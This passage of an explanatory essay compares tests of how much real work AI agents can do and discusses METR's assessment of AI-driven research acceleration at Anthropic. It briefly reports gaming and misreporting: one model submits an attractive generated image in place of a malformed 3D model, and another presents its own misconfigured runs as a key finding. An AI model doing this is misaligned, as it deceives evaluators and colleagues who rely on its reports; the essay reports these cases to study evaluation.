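The latest figure is about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. In 2025 many agents had an hour for each project, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second AI critiqued each result so that the agent could revise it. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5.

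Better test conditions can't explain most of the rise in scores, however. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4 percent even after the testers extended the time limit and added software. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent with the same tools and critic that Fable 5 used to score 15.8 percent. Fable 5's larger budget may account for some of its lead, though each dollar bought less work because its prices were higher.

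The change in conditions affects how to interpret the early scores, because a project that an agent failed to complete may still have been feasible with more time, better software or a second agent to check the work. The 2.5 percent score in 2025 was therefore a minimum for what machines could do.

A pass is good evidence only if the judges can recognize bad work. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of the model. It instead made an attractive picture with an image generator, and evaluators had to open the model to discover that it was crude and malformed. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 percent, almost three times the 6.25 percent from human evaluators.

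Even a perfect score wouldn't show that machines could replace freelancers. Clients often change their minds or discover what they want only after seeing a draft, whereas the agents get one complete brief. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents score highly, people will spend less time producing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

### An employer's own standard

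The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, so it didn't have to imagine what a reasonable client would accept. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor did, so whether AI could do that task depended on which worker Epoch compared it with.

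An agent can meet 82 percent of the requirements without completing 82 percent of the tasks. If it meets four out of five requirements on each of ten tasks, it averages 80 percent, but a manager would send back all ten. The missing requirements may also be the hard ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes an earlier round of the same trial, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, so a colleague who trusted the write-up would have been worse off than one who had received nothing.

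The score of zero tasks also depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers remove every task that AI learns to do, the share it can do will stay close to zero however much it improves. A milestone therefore needs a fixed list of tasks.

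### Thousands of text tasks, graded by workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested a much broader range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They used GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks that involved text and on which AI might save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. From 6,648 of these, they produced about 12,000 specific assignments. They gave each assignment to five of 41 language models, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would probably judge them.

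| Standard, with no further editing | Answers that met it |
|---|---|
| At least good enough to use (7 or higher) | 60% |
| At least as good as an average worker's (8 or higher) | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27% |

The same answers could therefore support saying that AI does most of this work or about a quarter of it. The lowest figure is the closest match for HLMI, which requires machines to do tasks "better" than workers, while an employer who wanted usable work would look at the highest.

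All three figures apply only to work that GPT-4 had classified as suitable for AI. Mertens and colleagues also excluded purely physical tasks, so the best result for any group of occupations, 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair, doesn't measure how well language models could do physical repairs. The averages include older and smaller models, so they are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' rate of usable answers rose from 60 percent in mid-2024 to 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, the rate would reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario, since progress might slow.

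### Why the three tests disagree

| Test | Work | Standard | Best or average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | As good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | 41.3% of projects (best model) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Regular work at one research group | Everything required of an employee | No tasks |
| O\*NET text tasks | Separate assignments across most occupations | Usable without editing | 60% of answers (average of 41 models) |

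The results are compatible because the tests count different units of work. Suppose a project requires five pieces of work and fails if any one is bad. If an agent gets each piece right 60 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 percent, of projects. At 90 percent for each piece, it completes 59 percent. A moderate improvement on single assignments can produce a very large improvement on whole projects. Real mistakes aren't independent, and the tests cover different kinds of work, so this calculation can't be used to predict one test's score from another's.

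AI scores can depend on the kind of work tested, even when the models are of similar age. According to Brand and Burnham, the top scores in February 2026 were 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index, 74 percent on OpenAI's GDPval, and 30 percent on APEX-Agents, which tests work in banking, consulting and corporate law. All three are intended to measure economically valuable work. GDPval's tasks took people seven hours on average and those in APEX-Agents only two, so longer tasks were not always harder for AI.

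The two larger studies confirm that, outside software, the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Mertens and colleagues found that the share of usable answers averaged 60 percent and fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took people ten times as long. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects did not have a lower pass rate. Current models can write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly. So METR's measure of the longest software task a model can complete, which LEAP used for a forecast, can't be used to measure progress across all jobs.

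None of these tests settles Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a laboratory can't reproduce a workplace. But they show that researchers can measure a good deal about what AI can do before it is adopted, if they name the work and the standard. For example, others can check the claim that AI can do 41.3 percent of these 240 projects as well as the freelancers who did them, but the index doesn't measure what share of all remote work AI can do.

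### When the builder is the first user

In the invented example, nine years passed between the first contract-drafting machine and its use by half of law firms. This lag should be shorter in AI research than in any other work, because the people who build the machines are also the first to use them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone for the coding part of this work. It defines an "automated coder" as AI that can fully automate coding at a company trying to build AGI, replacing its entire coding staff. The group has also described the milestone as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

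Neither version requires the company to lay anyone off, so both concern what AI can do. But they could be met at different times. A company might prefer its AI to its engineers even if the AI still failed at a tenth of the coding, as long as its researchers could do the rest. That would meet the version about choice but not the one about full automation. Taken literally, only the version about choice depends on what the AI costs to run.

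Employment figures wouldn't show either date. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, according to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. The junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27 to 9 percent. But the company was hiring more technical staff overall, so anyone waiting for its workforce to shrink would have seen no sign of automation.

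Nor does automating the coding automatically make research much faster. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

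1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/12).

This equals 2 when *s* is about 55 percent. Even if AI did that 55 percent instantly, the factor would rise only to 2.2, because the other 45 percent would take as long as before. A company could therefore have an automated coder and still progress only about twice as fast. The figure of 12 is also doubtful, since it comes from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) judged that a staff survey Anthropic relied on in an earlier risk report gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

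### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured the speed-up itself in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main estimates:

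| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

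METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the rate of progress doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but it was much less certain about AI's exact share. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team about that share.

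The limit to "well-specified tasks" matters because Epoch found that AI was better at clearly defined work than at work that required judgment. Progress on clearly defined work may therefore overstate progress on research as a whole. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted METR's conclusion that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. AI can evidently speed up research a good deal before it can replace researchers.

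Some of the evidence came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A milestone like LEAP's, which counts only commercially available models, would exclude these, even though Anthropic was already using them to help build their successors.

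### A threshold that an expectation can meet

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

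The dispute over an earlier report shows why observation alone makes a poor trigger. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. With estimates this uncertain, nobody can tell a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read its later assessment as showing that the threshold had probably been crossed.

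A company gains time by acting when it expects research to speed up. Suppose its research starts running at twice the old speed in January 2027, and evaluators need six months of results to be sure. A threshold that requires observation would be met in July. If the company predicts the change in October 2026, it gets nine more months of warning. Those months matter more than usual, because the company makes a year's worth of progress at the old speed in the six months after January. If it waited for proof, it would be securing its systems against models a generation better than the ones it had measured.

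For this purpose, the company may not need to think the speed-up is likely. If extra security costs $100 million and would prevent a loss of $5 billion, it is worth buying once the chance of needing it exceeds 2 percent. The threshold for taking precautions can therefore be far lower than the threshold for announcing that something has happened.

However, outsiders can't check what a company expects. They can dispute a measurement by asking for the data, but two honest researchers can look at the same data and expect different things. The company's interests may also affect its judgment. Declaring that it has met a safety threshold can bring costly obligations, which gives it a reason to delay. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. This doesn't show that either motive influenced its statement.

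Later events may not show whether the expectation of a speed-up was correct. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies did so and the speed-up never came, it might still have come had they not slowed down.

A company could make its expectation easier to check by stating a probability, a date and a measure. For example, it could give a 70 percent chance that its benchmark index will grow at least twice as fast over the next twelve months as it did before October 2025, provided the company doesn't deliberately slow down. A series of such forecasts would show whether the company tends to expect too much or too little. A single one can't be proved wrong, since events with a 70 percent chance often fail to happen.

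A company's observations are easier to check only if others can see them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted this made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the details would increase the risks METR was worried about. The public therefore has to trust METR's account of what has happened, much as it has to trust Anthropic's forecasts. An evaluator with access to private data could reduce this problem in both cases. Anthropic could give METR its forecasts in advance, and METR could later publish how accurate they were without revealing how the models were built.
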